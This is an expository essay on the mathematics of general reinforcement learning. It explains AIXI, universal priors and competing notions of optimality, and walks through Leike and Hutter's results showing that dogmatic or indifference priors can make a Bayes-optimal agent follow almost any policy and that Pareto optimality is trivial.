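# How strong are the optimality guarantees of general reinforcement learning?

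## What does it mean for a learning agent to be optimal in an unknown environment?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. To simplify the problem, most of the theory assumes that the agent can see everything relevant, that the world has finitely many states, and that the agent can recover from any mistake. General reinforcement learning drops these assumptions and studies how an agent should act when its environment could be anything that a computer program can describe. The field's central object is AIXI, an idealised agent introduced by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argued that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

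Calling a learning agent optimal requires a standard of optimality, and it is far from obvious which standard suits an agent that starts out ignorant of its environment. The agent could work out the best course of action if it knew the environment, but it has to spend time learning about it first, and in the meantime it will sometimes act badly, perhaps irreparably. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, lists eight candidate notions of optimality for such agents. A policy can meet one of them perfectly and fail another by as wide a margin as the definitions allow.

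### The interaction cycle and the value of a policy

At each time step t, the agent outputs an action, and the environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor commands and data packets sent over a network, the observations are camera and sensor data, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

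The *history* h is the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. In the general setting, no shorter summary is enough, because any detail of the past might matter later. A *policy* π is a rule that maps the history to the next action, or to a probability for each action. A policy is a fixed function, but it can still describe an agent that learns. As Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one function can behave one way on histories shorter than 100 steps and quite differently on longer ones, and it can fit its actions to whatever the history reveals. An *environment* ν is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept (an observation and a reward), given the history and the latest action. The environment that the agent is actually in is written μ.

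The agent's aim is to collect reward, but a sum of rewards over an endless future may be infinite. Theorists therefore weight the reward at step k by a discount γₖ, chosen so that all the weights together have a finite sum. Write Γₜ for the weight that remains from step t onwards, Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + …. The *value* of policy π in environment ν, after a history h that leads up to step t, is then

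V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[ γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + … ],

where E is the expectation over futures in which π acts in ν, starting from h. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values do too. A value of 1 means full reward at every remaining step that carries weight, and a value of 0 means no reward at any of them. The best value that any policy can reach from h is V*(ν, h). If the sets of actions and percepts are finite, some policy attains it.

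The long-run results depend on the division by Γₜ because the remaining weight goes to zero over time. Without the division, every policy's value would also go to zero, so the difference between a good policy and a terrible one would vanish and any policy would count as optimal in the long run.

Discounting also determines how far ahead the agent looks. The *effective horizon* at step t is the smallest number of steps k after which at most a negligible share ε of the remaining weight is left, so that Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ ≤ ε. Under geometric discounting, the usual choice in practice, γₖ is the k-th power of a constant below 1. With a constant of 0.99 and ε at one per cent, the effective horizon is 459 steps at any age. If the weights fall off as 1/k² instead, the horizon is about 99 times the agent's age, so an agent at step 1,000 looks about 99,000 steps ahead. This matters a good deal because an agent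 may have to follow an untried course of action for a whole effective horizon to find out whether it is better.

### Why the class contains every computable environment

An agent that knows nothing about its environment still needs a set of possible environments to consider. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the standard set is the finite *Markov decision processes*. In these, the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, so the latest observation fully describes the current state. Learning algorithms for these processes typically rely on visiting every state many times. Theorists therefore commonly assume that the process is *ergodic*, meaning that every state can be reached from every other. Video games fit this assumption well, since a program that loses at an Atari game goes back to the start and plays again. The assumption can fail for a robot, which may be unable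 to recover after driving off a cliff.

General reinforcement learning covers the class of all environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. These include environments that the agent observes only in part, environments whose rules change after a million steps, and environments whose rules never settle into a pattern that a finite-state machine could track. Cohen and colleagues give an example of the last kind, in which the agent receives no observations and gets a reward of 1 whenever it correctly labels the number of the current time step "prime" or "composite". A short program can run this environment, but no finite set of states can represent it.

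The class also contains *traps*, parts of an environment that the agent cannot leave and where reward may stay low forever. Leike illustrates the problem with a pair of environments due to Hutter. In the first, action α leads to a reward of 0 at every step from then on ("hell"), and action β leads to a reward of 1 ("heaven"). The second swaps the two actions. The agent gets no evidence about which environment it is in until it has taken its first action, and by then it can no longer change its rewards.

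Leike justifies such a wide class, despite these problems, by arguing that the real world is too complicated to fit a template fixed in advance, while computability is a weak assumption. The current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and a physical system of finite size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. Cohen and colleagues add that an algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse on another kind, whereas one designed for ergodic environments can fail catastrophically outside them, because the ergodicity assumption rules out catastrophes.

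Both reasons seem sound, though they leave room for an intermediate class. The set of all computable environments includes many that nobody expects to meet, some of which could be designed to defeat one particular policy. A guarantee across the whole class is therefore valuable, but a failure in one of its environments does not by itself show that an agent would fail in any that matter.

### The universal mixture and AIXI

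An agent can act under uncertainty by giving each possible environment a prior weight and choosing the actions that score best on the weighted average. AIXI is the agent that does this over the largest useful set of environments.

For technical reasons, the list extends slightly beyond the computable environments to include every *lower semicomputable* one, meaning an environment whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below, possibly with no way to tell how close the approximation is. A program can enumerate all of these environments, but not the computable ones alone. Their probabilities may also add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, mention that the missing probability can be read as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, but they regard it mainly as a technical trick.

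A *universal prior* w assigns a positive weight w(ν) to every environment in this class, with the weights summing to at most 1. The usual choice follows Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s and favours simple environments:

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

Here K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Program length depends on the machine that runs the program, so the definition requires choosing a *universal Turing machine*, a computer that can run every program, and this choice determines which environments count as simple.

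The *universal mixture* ξ is the weighted average of all these environments:

ξ = Σ w(ν) ν.

For a given sequence of actions, the probability that ξ assigns to a sequence of percepts is the sum over all ν of w(ν) times the probability that ν assigns to it. Up to details that do not matter here, this is also the probability that the universal machine prints those percepts when it is given the agent's actions and an endless string of coin flips, which it treats as a program.

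The agent learns by updating the weights of the environments with Bayes' rule, so it needs no separate learning mechanism. After a history h, the weight of each environment ν changes from w(ν) to w(ν) · ν(h)/ξ(h), where ν(h) and ξ(h) are the probabilities that ν and ξ give to the percepts in h, given the actions in h. An environment gains weight if it gave the percepts a higher probability than ξ did, and its weight falls to zero if it gave them probability zero. After h, a policy's value in ξ is the average of its values in the individual environments under the updated weights.

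*AIXI* is the policy that is optimal in ξ. At every history it takes an action that begins the best available plan:

V(AIXI, ξ, h) = V*(ξ, h) for every history h.

Finding that action would require building a tree of possible futures, averaging over percepts wherever the environment moves and taking the maximum wherever the agent moves. The calculation must go as deep as the discount requires and cover infinitely many environments, and Leike proves that no computer can do it. AIXI is therefore an ideal, useful for studying what an agent with unlimited computing power could achieve.

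Strictly speaking, AIXI is a family of policies, although Hutter described the theory as free of adjustable parameters. When two actions tie for the best value, the agent can take either, and each choice of universal Turing machine gives a different ξ and so a different AIXI. One of the main disputes is over how much the choice of machine matters.

### What "optimal" can mean

A policy π is *optimal in the true environment μ* if V(π, μ, h) = V*(μ, h) for every history h. Hutter remarks that when the environment is known and deterministic and the agent's lifetime is finite, finding such a policy is trivial in principle, because one can examine every possible behaviour and take the best. An agent that has to learn its environment can't use this definition as a target, because no single policy is optimal in both heaven-and-hell environments, let alone in all computable ones. In *On the Foundations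 of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) finds that some of the definitions in use are too strong for any agent to satisfy, while others are so weak that satisfying them means little.

*Bayes optimality* replaces the unknown μ with the agent's own mixture ξ. A policy π is Bayes-optimal if V(π, ξ, h) = V*(ξ, h) for every h. AIXI satisfies this by construction. In the heaven-and-hell pair, suppose an agent's prior puts weight 0.9 on the environment where β leads to heaven and 0.1 on the other. The Bayes-optimal first action is β, with an expected value of 0.9. If the agent is in the second environment, it then receives no reward forever, yet it remains Bayes-optimal. With the weights reversed, the Bayes-optimal first action would be α, so the value of the standard depends on the quality of the prior.

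*Pareto optimality* does not weight the environments. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy has at least as high a value at the start in every environment of the class and a strictly higher one in at least one. In the pair of trap environments, both α and β are Pareto optimal first moves, because each is the better move in one of the two environments.

The remaining definitions concern the long run. The idea is to forgive the agent its early mistakes and ask whether it eventually does as well as an agent that knew the environment all along. Everything turns on how one measures "eventually" and "as well". A policy has *strong asymptotic optimality* if, in every environment μ of the class,

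V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0 with probability 1

as the history h grows, where h is the history that π itself produces in μ. It has *weak asymptotic optimality* if the same gap goes to zero only on average over time: add up the gaps at steps 1 to t, divide by t, and the result tends to zero with probability 1. Between individual steps the gap may keep jumping back up.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference between strong and weak asymptotic optimality with a two-armed bandit, an environment without observations in which the reward depends only on the latest action. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0. Action 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 0. The optimal policy always chooses action 1 and has a value of 2/3. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the policy's probability of choosing action 1 to tend to 1, while weak asymptotic optimality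 requires only that the proportion of steps on which the agent chooses action 1 tend to 1.

Suppose an agent with geometric discounting at 0.9 chooses action 1 except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it tries action 0 again in case something has changed. Each test loses a third of a reward in expectation, and the next step carries a tenth of the agent's remaining discount weight, so just before every test the agent's value is about 0.633 when 0.667 was attainable. This gap recurs forever, so the agent fails the strong criterion in this bandit. By step 1,000,000, however, it has made only 20 tests and its average gap is close to zero, so it passes the weak criterion.

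A second agent tests at random, with probability 1/t at step t. It also never stops testing, but the chance of a test at any particular step shrinks towards zero. The gap in expected reward shrinks with it, so the agent meets the strong criterion. Even strong asymptotic optimality therefore allows infinitely many bad actions, provided that they become rare and hard to predict.

Leike also uses *asymptotic optimality in mean*, in which the expected size of the gap goes to zero as t grows. The strong version implies it, but in general neither the weak version nor the version in mean implies the other. An agent could satisfy all of these definitions and still behave very badly for an arbitrarily long finite time. A *probably approximately correct* guarantee would fix this by giving a time step after which, with a stated high probability, the gap stays below a stated size. Leike thinks concrete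 results of that kind are likely impossible for a class of environments this large.

A second, deeper weakness is that asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best that any policy could do *from where the agent now is*, because both terms of the gap start from the agent's current history. Once the agent that took the wrong first action has landed in hell, every policy has a value of zero, so the gap is zero and the agent is acting optimally from then on. Cohen and colleagues observe the same of traps in general.

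*Regret* compares a policy with the best possible policy, starting from the first step. Over m steps, it is the highest expected total reward that any policy could have collected, minus the expected total that this policy collects, without discounting. Regret is *sublinear* if, divided by m, it tends to zero. In the bandit, the agent that tests at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has sublinear regret, which is 20 × 1/3, or under 7, after a million steps. In the trap pair, choosing α gives a regret of m in one environment and 0 in the other, and choosing β gives the reverse. Tossing a coin to decide between them gives m/2 in both. No policy has sublinear regret in both environments, so none has it in every computable environment.

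Hutter's older term *self-optimizing* describes a policy whose expected average reward over a lifetime of m steps approaches the best attainable average as m grows, in every environment of the class. In this undiscounted form, the requirement is equivalent to sublinear regret, so no policy can meet it in both environments of the trap pair, for the same reason as before. Leike and Hutter accordingly note that no policy is self-optimizing for the class of all computable environments.

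Traps thus divide the long-run criteria into two groups. Regret and self-optimization count the loss when an agent falls into a trap, and no agent can satisfy them across the whole class of environments. Asymptotic optimality may still be achievable across the class, but only because it stops counting the loss once the agent is trapped. Pursuing it even seems to make an agent more likely to fall into a trap, since ruling out every better alternative requires trying actions that may be dangerous.

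### Agents outside and inside their environment

All of these definitions assume that the agent is separate from its environment. Hutter originally modeled the two as Turing machines, each with a private work tape, joined by one tape that carries actions to the environment and another that carries percepts back. Such an agent is *Cartesian*, after Descartes' separation of mind from body (Leike's word is "dualistic"). It interacts with its environment only through actions and percepts, so even death appears only as a change in the percepts, such as rewards that stay at zero or a stream of percepts that stops. This model is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but not for a robot, whose computer is part of the physical world that the robot is trying to predict and change. An *embedded* agent is part of the environment it acts in and reasons about. The environment runs the agent's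 computations and can damage or alter them. The agent may be able to alter them too, including the part that delivers its reward. (Hutter describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but he means only that it interacts with one.) Leike, who kept to the Cartesian model, judged in 2016 that the theory of decision-making for embedded agents was still underdeveloped.

A theory of agents that drops the Cartesian assumption would seem to lose its optimality guarantees, because the definitions above have no obvious meaning without a boundary between agent and environment. How serious that loss is depends on what the guarantees are worth where they do apply. The Cartesian agent is the favourable case, since it has unlimited computing power and a mind that nothing in the environment can directly alter. If even this agent can achieve only optimality relative to a prior that somebody had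 to choose, or long-run optimality that it may reach by falling into a trap, then an embedded agent loses much less than the word "optimal" suggests.

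## How can the choice of prior make a Bayes-optimal agent follow almost any policy?

AIXI is Bayes-optimal only relative to its universal mixture ξ, which depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. Hutter at first thought this choice hardly mattered. In his original 2000 report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, he saw only one significant arbitrary choice in the model, which was how far ahead the agent looks. In his later account, he mentioned the machine but wrote that AIXI depends on it only "slightly".

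This optimism had a sound basis in the theory of prediction. Suppose a predictor with a universal prior guesses a computable sequence one bit at a time. The number of wrong guesses is at most a fixed multiple of K, the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant, because any universal machine can run another's programs with a *compiler*, a fixed piece of code that translates them. Theorists call this an *invariance theorem*. A change of machine therefore adds at most a fixed number of errors.

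Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that there can be no general invariance theorem for AIXI. Some universal prior makes AIXI follow nearly any given computable policy, though the prior needed depends on the policy.

### Mixing another environment into the prior

Take a universal mixture ξ whose prior w a program can approximate from below, and take any environment ρ in the class. Choose two fractions c and d, with c above zero, d not negative, and c + d at most 1. The lemma says that

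ξ′ = c·ξ + d·ρ

is again a universal mixture. To check this, read off the prior that belongs to ξ′. Every environment ν has the weight c·w(ν), and ρ has an extra d on top. All the weights are positive because c is, and they sum to at most c + d. The definition of a universal prior asks for nothing else.

So an agent can have a universal prior and still be almost certain of one particular environment before it has seen anything. With c = 0.001 and d = 0.999, it starts out about 99.9 per cent sure of ρ, whatever ρ is, and every other environment keeps some positive weight. This would do a predictor little harm, because cutting every weight to a thousandth is like making every program 10 bits longer, and the data would soon reduce ρ's weight if ρ were wrong. But an agent's data depend on its actions, so one can look for a ρ that gives the agent no reason ever to test it.

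### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter construct an environment ρ from any computable policy π. As long as the agent has always followed π, ρ gives each percept the same probability as ξ does. Once the agent deviates from π, it enters the same "hell" as in the trap environments, where it receives a reward of 0 and the same blank observation forever. The environment ρ belongs to the class because a program can approximate ρ from below by approximating ξ from below and computing π's actions.

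Now choose a small number ε and mix:

ξ′ = ½·ρ + (ε/2)·ξ.

By the lemma, ξ′ is a universal mixture. Leike and Hutter call its prior the *dogmatic prior*. They prove that, for every history h in which the agent has followed π so far, if V(π, ξ, h) > ε, meaning that π's expected future reward under the original mixture ξ is more than ε, then the action π prescribes next is the only optimal action in ξ′.

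The proof begins with what the agent believes after such a history. Since the agent has never deviated, ρ and ξ have given exactly the same probability to everything it has seen, so ρ(h) = ξ(h). It follows that ξ′(h) = ½·ξ(h) + (ε/2)·ξ(h) = ((1 + ε)/2)·ξ(h), and Bayes' rule gives ρ the weight

½ · ρ(h)/ξ′(h) = 1/(1 + ε).

The remaining weight, ε/(1 + ε), belongs to ξ. These weights do not depend on the history. However long the agent follows π, its confidence in ρ stays the same, because following π never produces evidence that distinguishes ρ from ξ.

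If the agent keeps following π, ρ and ξ assign the same probabilities to what follows, so the value of continuing is V(π, ξ, h), which is more than ε. If it does anything else, ρ's part of the mixture contributes nothing to the value, and ξ's part contributes at most ε/(1 + ε), since no value exceeds 1. The total is less than ε, so following π is strictly better.

If ε = 0.1, the weight on ρ is 1/1.1, or about 0.909, at every step, and ξ has the other 0.091. Even if some forbidden action led to full reward forever under ξ, the agent would value that action at no more than 0.091, but it expects more than 0.1 from following π.

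Strangely, this agent avoids an experiment that would settle the question. Under ρ, any deviation is certain to lead to zero reward, so one positive reward after a deviation would reduce the weight of ρ to zero. The agent has already taken into account what it could learn, and it correctly concludes, given its beliefs, that the experiment is not worth the risk. Someone who was 91 per cent sure that a door led to hell, with no way back, would likewise be right to leave it shut if life on this side was bearable. In a LessWrong discussion, *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one commenter proposed that an operator could override the agent's controls and force such experiments on it during an initial learning phase.

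The theorem guarantees that the agent follows π only while π's expected value under ξ stays above ε. Once that value falls to ε or below, the agent may deviate because it has little left to lose, but it won't necessarily do so. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the value of π has dropped to 0.05. To the agent, deviating is worth at most 0.091 times its expected value under ξ, so the agent keeps following π unless some other action has an expected value of at least 0.55 under ξ, eleven times that of π. Whoever chooses the prior also chooses ε, and setting it to one in a million guarantees that the agent follows π until π's expected value is almost zero.

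In his thesis, Leike gave a version of the result that does not need ρ, a single environment containing a copy of the whole mixture ξ. He pairs every environment ν with a counterpart that behaves like ν as long as the agent follows π and gives zero reward forever once it deviates. The new prior transfers a share 1 − ε of each environment's weight to its counterpart. The argument then works as before, even for classes of environments that do not contain their own mixture. The class must still contain traps, because if every mistake in every environment were reversible, it would contain no such counterparts.

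### From one policy to nearly all of them

Under the escape condition, a policy that earns almost nothing should drive AIXI to break away, so Leike and Hutter choose ε to suit the policy. They show in Corollary 8 that for any computable policy π and any margin ε, there is a universal mixture whose AIXI performs within ε of π, measured from the first step, in every environment. The environment need not be computable, because the corollary is about how the agent behaves and doesn't depend on what it learns.

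The proof uses an effective horizon k, chosen so that less than a share ε of the discount weight lies beyond it (459 steps in the earlier example). The sets of actions and percepts are finite, so there are only finitely many histories of at most k steps. Under ξ, the expected reward from π is positive after each of these histories, so the smallest of these expected rewards is also positive. If the dogmatic prior has a threshold ε′ below this minimum, the escape condition cannot apply during the first k steps. The agent therefore copies π for those steps, and its later actions change its value by less than ε.

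The threshold ε′ may have to be extremely small. In some histories of 459 steps, π has never earned any reward, and after such a history its expected future reward under ξ may be close to zero. Forcing AIXI to follow a disastrous policy can therefore require a very lopsided prior. For a mediocre policy that reliably earns a third of the possible reward, a threshold of 0.1 can be enough, so the prior need not be as lopsided.

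Corollary 9 covers agents with a finite lifetime of m steps, for which all discount weights after step m are zero. Here the imitation is exact. For any deterministic policy there is a universal mixture in which that policy's actions are the only optimal ones for the agent's whole life. The policy need not be computable, since a finite table can list everything that it does in m steps. Leike and Hutter head this corollary "With Finite Lifetime Every Policy is an AIXI". (An AIXI that copies a bad policy also scores badly on measures of intelligence that use some other prior.)

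These results also show that, with some priors, AIXI fails even at simple tasks. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess and 0 for each wrong one. A policy that gets every third bit right has an average reward of 1/3. With a prior that is dogmatic about this policy, AIXI gets only a third of the bits right forever, whereas an agent that guessed by coin toss would get half of them right.

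A person who knew the rules of this task could work out the correct bit whenever the reward was 0, because there are only two possible answers. AIXI doesn't know that it is playing a prediction game. To learn that the opposite answer earns the opposite reward, it would have to give an answer that its prior makes too dangerous. Hutter had already noticed that ξ lacks this symmetry between answers and rewards, and gave that as the reason error bounds are harder to prove for AIXI than for a pure predictor.

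A dogmatic prior can make AIXI fail in bandit problems in the same way. In the earlier two-armed bandit, action 1 yields a reward twice as often as action 0. With a dogmatic prior for the policy "always choose action 0", AIXI can choose action 0 forever, unless early bad luck lowers its expectations to the threshold. In a Markov decision process, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI in any loop that yields some expected reward. Neither the bandit nor the prediction task contains a trap, so the danger that the agent avoids exists only in its prior. In the bandit, avoiding it means giving up half of the reward the agent could have.

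A decade later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites the dogmatic prior as a notable example of why AIXI need not converge to optimal behaviour. It also says that extra exploration can alleviate the problem, but an agent that explores this way no longer simply maximises expected reward under its prior.

### Why a one-step horizon removes the threat

In the prediction task, the dogmatic prior cannot stop AIXI from learning to predict the sequence if AIXI cares only about the next reward. Leike and Hutter remark that such an agent is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it".

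The escape condition explains why. For an agent with a long horizon, the policy that gets every third bit right is always worth about 1/3, because more correct guesses lie ahead even when the next one will be wrong. An agent with a one-step horizon counts only the next guess. Once ξ has learned the pattern of rewards, the value of π under ξ is close to zero at two steps out of every three. At those steps the agent loses almost nothing by trying the other answer, so it does, and that answer is correct. The resulting reward of 1 is impossible under ρ, so the dogma no longer constrains the agent from then on.

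Hutter had proved a general bound for this case, for sequences that a program can generate without randomness. In outline, the true environment μ has prior weight w(μ) and always assigns a reward of 1 to the correct answer. If the agent gives a wrong answer, environments with a combined weight of at least w(μ) must have assigned a reward of 1 to that answer. The actual reward is 0, so the agent discards those environments. The total weight is at most 1, so the agent can make at most 1/w(μ) errors, or about 2^K for a sequence with a K-bit program.

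This bound is a poor guarantee of good performance. For a sequence with a 20-bit program, it allows about a million errors, while a pure predictor makes a number of errors proportional to 20. Hutter suspected that a much better bound holds for AIXI but could not prove it. Still, the bound is finite for every universal prior, including dogmatic ones. For example, mixing in ρ with ε = 0.1 divides the weight of the true environment by 20, which multiplies the permitted number of errors by 20.

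A one-step horizon does not solve the problem in general, and Hutter considered it quite inadequate for the full theory. In a game such as chess, where the only reward comes at the end, an agent that looked one step ahead would have no reason to prefer any move over another until the last one. AIXI has to look further ahead to do more than predict, but this also makes it possible for a prior to deter it from exploring.

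### The indifference prior

The dogmatic prior requires a different mixture for each policy. Leike and Hutter also constructed a single mixture that makes every policy optimal for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps.

Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and let U be an ordinary universal machine. Recall that ξ comes from running U on a program made of coin flips. The new machine U′ sets aside the first m bits of its program as a *mask* and runs the rest on U. It combines the agent's actions with the mask before passing them to U, using *xor*, which flips an action if the corresponding mask bit is 1 and leaves it alone if the bit is 0.

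The mask bits are coin flips like the rest of the program, so each action is equally likely to reach U unchanged or flipped. Suppose an agent lives for two steps and chooses 1 and then 0. The four possible masks 00, 01, 10 and 11 turn its actions into 10, 11, 00 and 01. Any other pair of choices leads to the same four results in a different order. The probability of the percepts under the new mixture ξ′ is the average over all masks, so it does not depend on the agent's actions. Cryptographers use the same fact in the one-time pad, where a random key makes the transmitted text independent of the message.

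The agent's actions therefore have no effect on its expected rewards in ξ′ throughout its lifetime, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Experience doesn't help, because each step has its own mask bit and the earlier bits carry no information about it. With more than two actions, the construction replaces xor with modular addition.

This machine is much more artificial than the dogmatic one. Its designer has to know the agent's lifetime in advance and build it into the machine. If the agent lives longer than m steps, the mask runs out, later actions reach U unchanged, and the theorem fails. The machine also has no programs of m bits or fewer. Leike and Hutter point out that such a machine would spoil prediction too, because a guarantee of at most K errors does not constrain the first m guesses if the shortest program is longer than m bits.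 The indifference prior therefore exposes a weakness that AIXI shares with universal prediction, whereas the dogmatic prior harms only an agent that acts.

### How unusual are the bad machines?

All of these theorems show that some bad universal prior exists, but not that a machine nobody had tampered with would produce one. Leike and Hutter write of "unlucky or adversarial choices". One could judge how contrived a machine is by the length of the compiler it needs. If a machine U′ and an ordinary machine U can each simulate the other with a short compiler, they broadly agree on what is simple. Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits on the compiler length in both directions, and Leike later added a third machine.

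| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on the ordinary one | Extra bits to run the ordinary machine on the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Gödel (Leike) | K(U) + K(axioms of arithmetic) + a constant | 0 |

Here K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U simulate itself.

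For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, the formula in the right-hand column gives four bits. The formula fits the version in Leike's thesis, where ξ enters the mixture with weight ε. In the 2015 proof the weight is ε/2, or 0.05, which gives five bits. The one-bit difference is immaterial. With ε = 0.1, neither version reduces any environment's weight by more than a factor of 20, and even with ε at one in a million the figure is only 20 or 21 bits.

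Five bits matter little in prediction, where the invariance theorem implies only a handful of extra errors. But for AIXI, they can determine whether the agent ever explores. The left-hand column offers a little more protection because it includes K(π), so a complicated dogma requires a complicated machine. But "always choose action 0" is a very short program, and a limit on compiler length loose enough to allow a variety of machines would probably allow one that is dogmatic about this policy.

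The indifference prior looks different because a limit on compiler length would easily exclude it. For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, emulating the ordinary machine on the bad one takes 1,000 extra bits.

Leike's third machine shows that, for some agents, even a machine whose output is identical to U's guarantees nothing. The agent in this case is AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl searches all proofs up to a certain length for proofs that candidate programs never overestimate their expected reward. It then follows the verified program with the highest estimate. Leike's machine does the same as U, but it also searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and would output an impossibly high value if it found one. If the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine's output always matches U's. But by Gödel's theorem, the axioms cannot prove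 their own consistency, so they cannot prove that the machine will never output the impossible value. AIXItl therefore cannot verify any program and takes no action.

Leike and Hutter conclude that designers should regard machines like these as unnatural, but a definition of "natural" is still missing. A limit on compiler length cannot serve as one, because a machine's compiler length depends on the reference machine, which someone must also choose.

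## Do Pareto optimality and the Legg–Hutter intelligence score avoid this dependence?

Hutter defended AIXI's optimality in two other ways, but neither protects against a bad prior. First, AIXI is Pareto optimal, a property defined without a prior. But in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that ignores everything it observes. Second, AIXI gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Hutter developed with Shane Legg. That score contains a universal prior of its own, so it depends on the choice of machine just as AIXI does.

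### Why AIXI is Pareto optimal

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal for any class of environments and any positive prior weights. This means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Since every weight is positive, such a policy would have a higher weighted average performance than the Bayes-optimal policy, which by definition has the highest.

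The proof requires only positive weights, so it applies equally to an AIXI with a dogmatic prior. Hutter called Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an optimal agent and looked for a stronger one, since a rival policy might be preferable if it did slightly worse in a few environments and much better in many. He showed that a rival's total gains over a Bayes-optimal policy never exceed its total losses when each gain and loss is multiplied by the environment's prior weight. He called this property *balanced Pareto optimality*.

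How much a rival can gain depends heavily on the weights. Under the usual prior, 2^(−K(ν)), an environment with a 10-bit program has about a thousand times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. If a rival loses 0.01 of value in the 20-bit environment, it can gain at most about 0.00001 in the 10-bit one. If it loses 0.01 in the 10-bit environment instead, the theorem allows it a gain of about 10 in the 20-bit one, which is no limit because values never exceed 1. The balanced version is thus more demanding only because it depends on the prior again.

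### Why every other policy is Pareto optimal too

Leike and Hutter prove (Theorem 18) that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all the lower semicomputable environments. (The policies in their paper are deterministic.) Suppose, for contradiction, that a policy π is not Pareto optimal, so some policy σ does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. Then the two policies must choose different actions after some history h′ that both can produce, at a step k where discount weight remains.

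We can construct an environment that returns the percepts of h′ up to step k, whatever the agent does. If the agent's action at step k is the one π would take, the reward is 1 forever; otherwise it is 0 forever. Both policies collect the same rewards before step k, and from then on π gets full reward and σ gets nothing. The value of π is therefore higher by Γₖ/Γ₁, the share of the discount weight that remains at step k. With geometric discounting at 0.99 and a split at step 100, the difference is about 0.37. So σ does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

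Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment" of π. It is computable even if π is not, because its program contains only a finite history and one action.

A policy may need many buddies to be Pareto optimal. In a class containing only the earlier two-armed bandit, "always choose action 0" is not Pareto optimal, because "always choose action 1" does better. If we add a buddy environment where choosing action 0 first leads to heaven and choosing action 1 first leads to hell, "always choose action 1" no longer does at least as well in every environment. But a policy that chooses action 0 once and action 1 ever after still does. Ruling out that policy takes another buddy, where the action at step 2 determines whether the policy reaches heaven or hell. The class of all computable environments contains a buddy for every step and history at which a rival could depart from π.

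Leaving out exotic environments does not rescue the criterion, because a buddy needs only enough states to count to k, plus one state for heaven and one for hell. Leike and Hutter point out that Pareto optimality is therefore trivial for smaller classes too, such as partially observable finite-state environments. The proof relies on traps, so it does not carry over to classes in which every mistake is reversible.

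### Does Pareto optimality mean more for prediction?

In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter proved that the mixture ξ is also Pareto optimal as a predictor. The result holds for the expected number of errors, and for the squared distance and relative entropy between the predicted and true probabilities. For squared distance and relative entropy, he proved the stronger result that any predictor at least as good as ξ in every environment must make the same predictions as ξ. With squared distance, this is because another predictor's distance from the true probabilities, averaged over the environments, exceeds ξ's by the squared distance between the two predictors. If the other predictor is never worse than ξ, this excess must be zero, so the two make the same predictions.

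This result excludes very little in the universal class, though it seems more substantial than the result for agents. A computable predictor assigns probabilities to sequences, so it defines an environment that generates data with those probabilities. In that environment its predicted probabilities are correct, and another predictor can do as well only by making the same predictions. Every computable predictor that gives every possible next symbol a nonzero probability is therefore Pareto optimal in the same strong sense as ξ.

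Pareto optimality also excludes no predictor when we count errors over all binary sequences of length n. Every predictor gets half the bits wrong on average, so none can make fewer errors than another on one sequence without making more on some other. The criterion can exclude some predictors when the class of sequences is smaller. Hutter notes that even the mixture can fail it when one measures absolute rather than squared distance.

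Hutter called Pareto optimality "sort of a minimal demand" on a predictor and acknowledged that it does not settle the choice of weights, since any positive weights give a Pareto-optimal predictor. Prediction, unlike action, also has a separate guarantee that is not very sensitive to the prior. The total expected squared error of ξ is at most ln(1/w(μ)), where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. This bound is about 14 for an environment with a 20-bit program, and cutting the environment's weight to a thousandth of its value adds only about 7.

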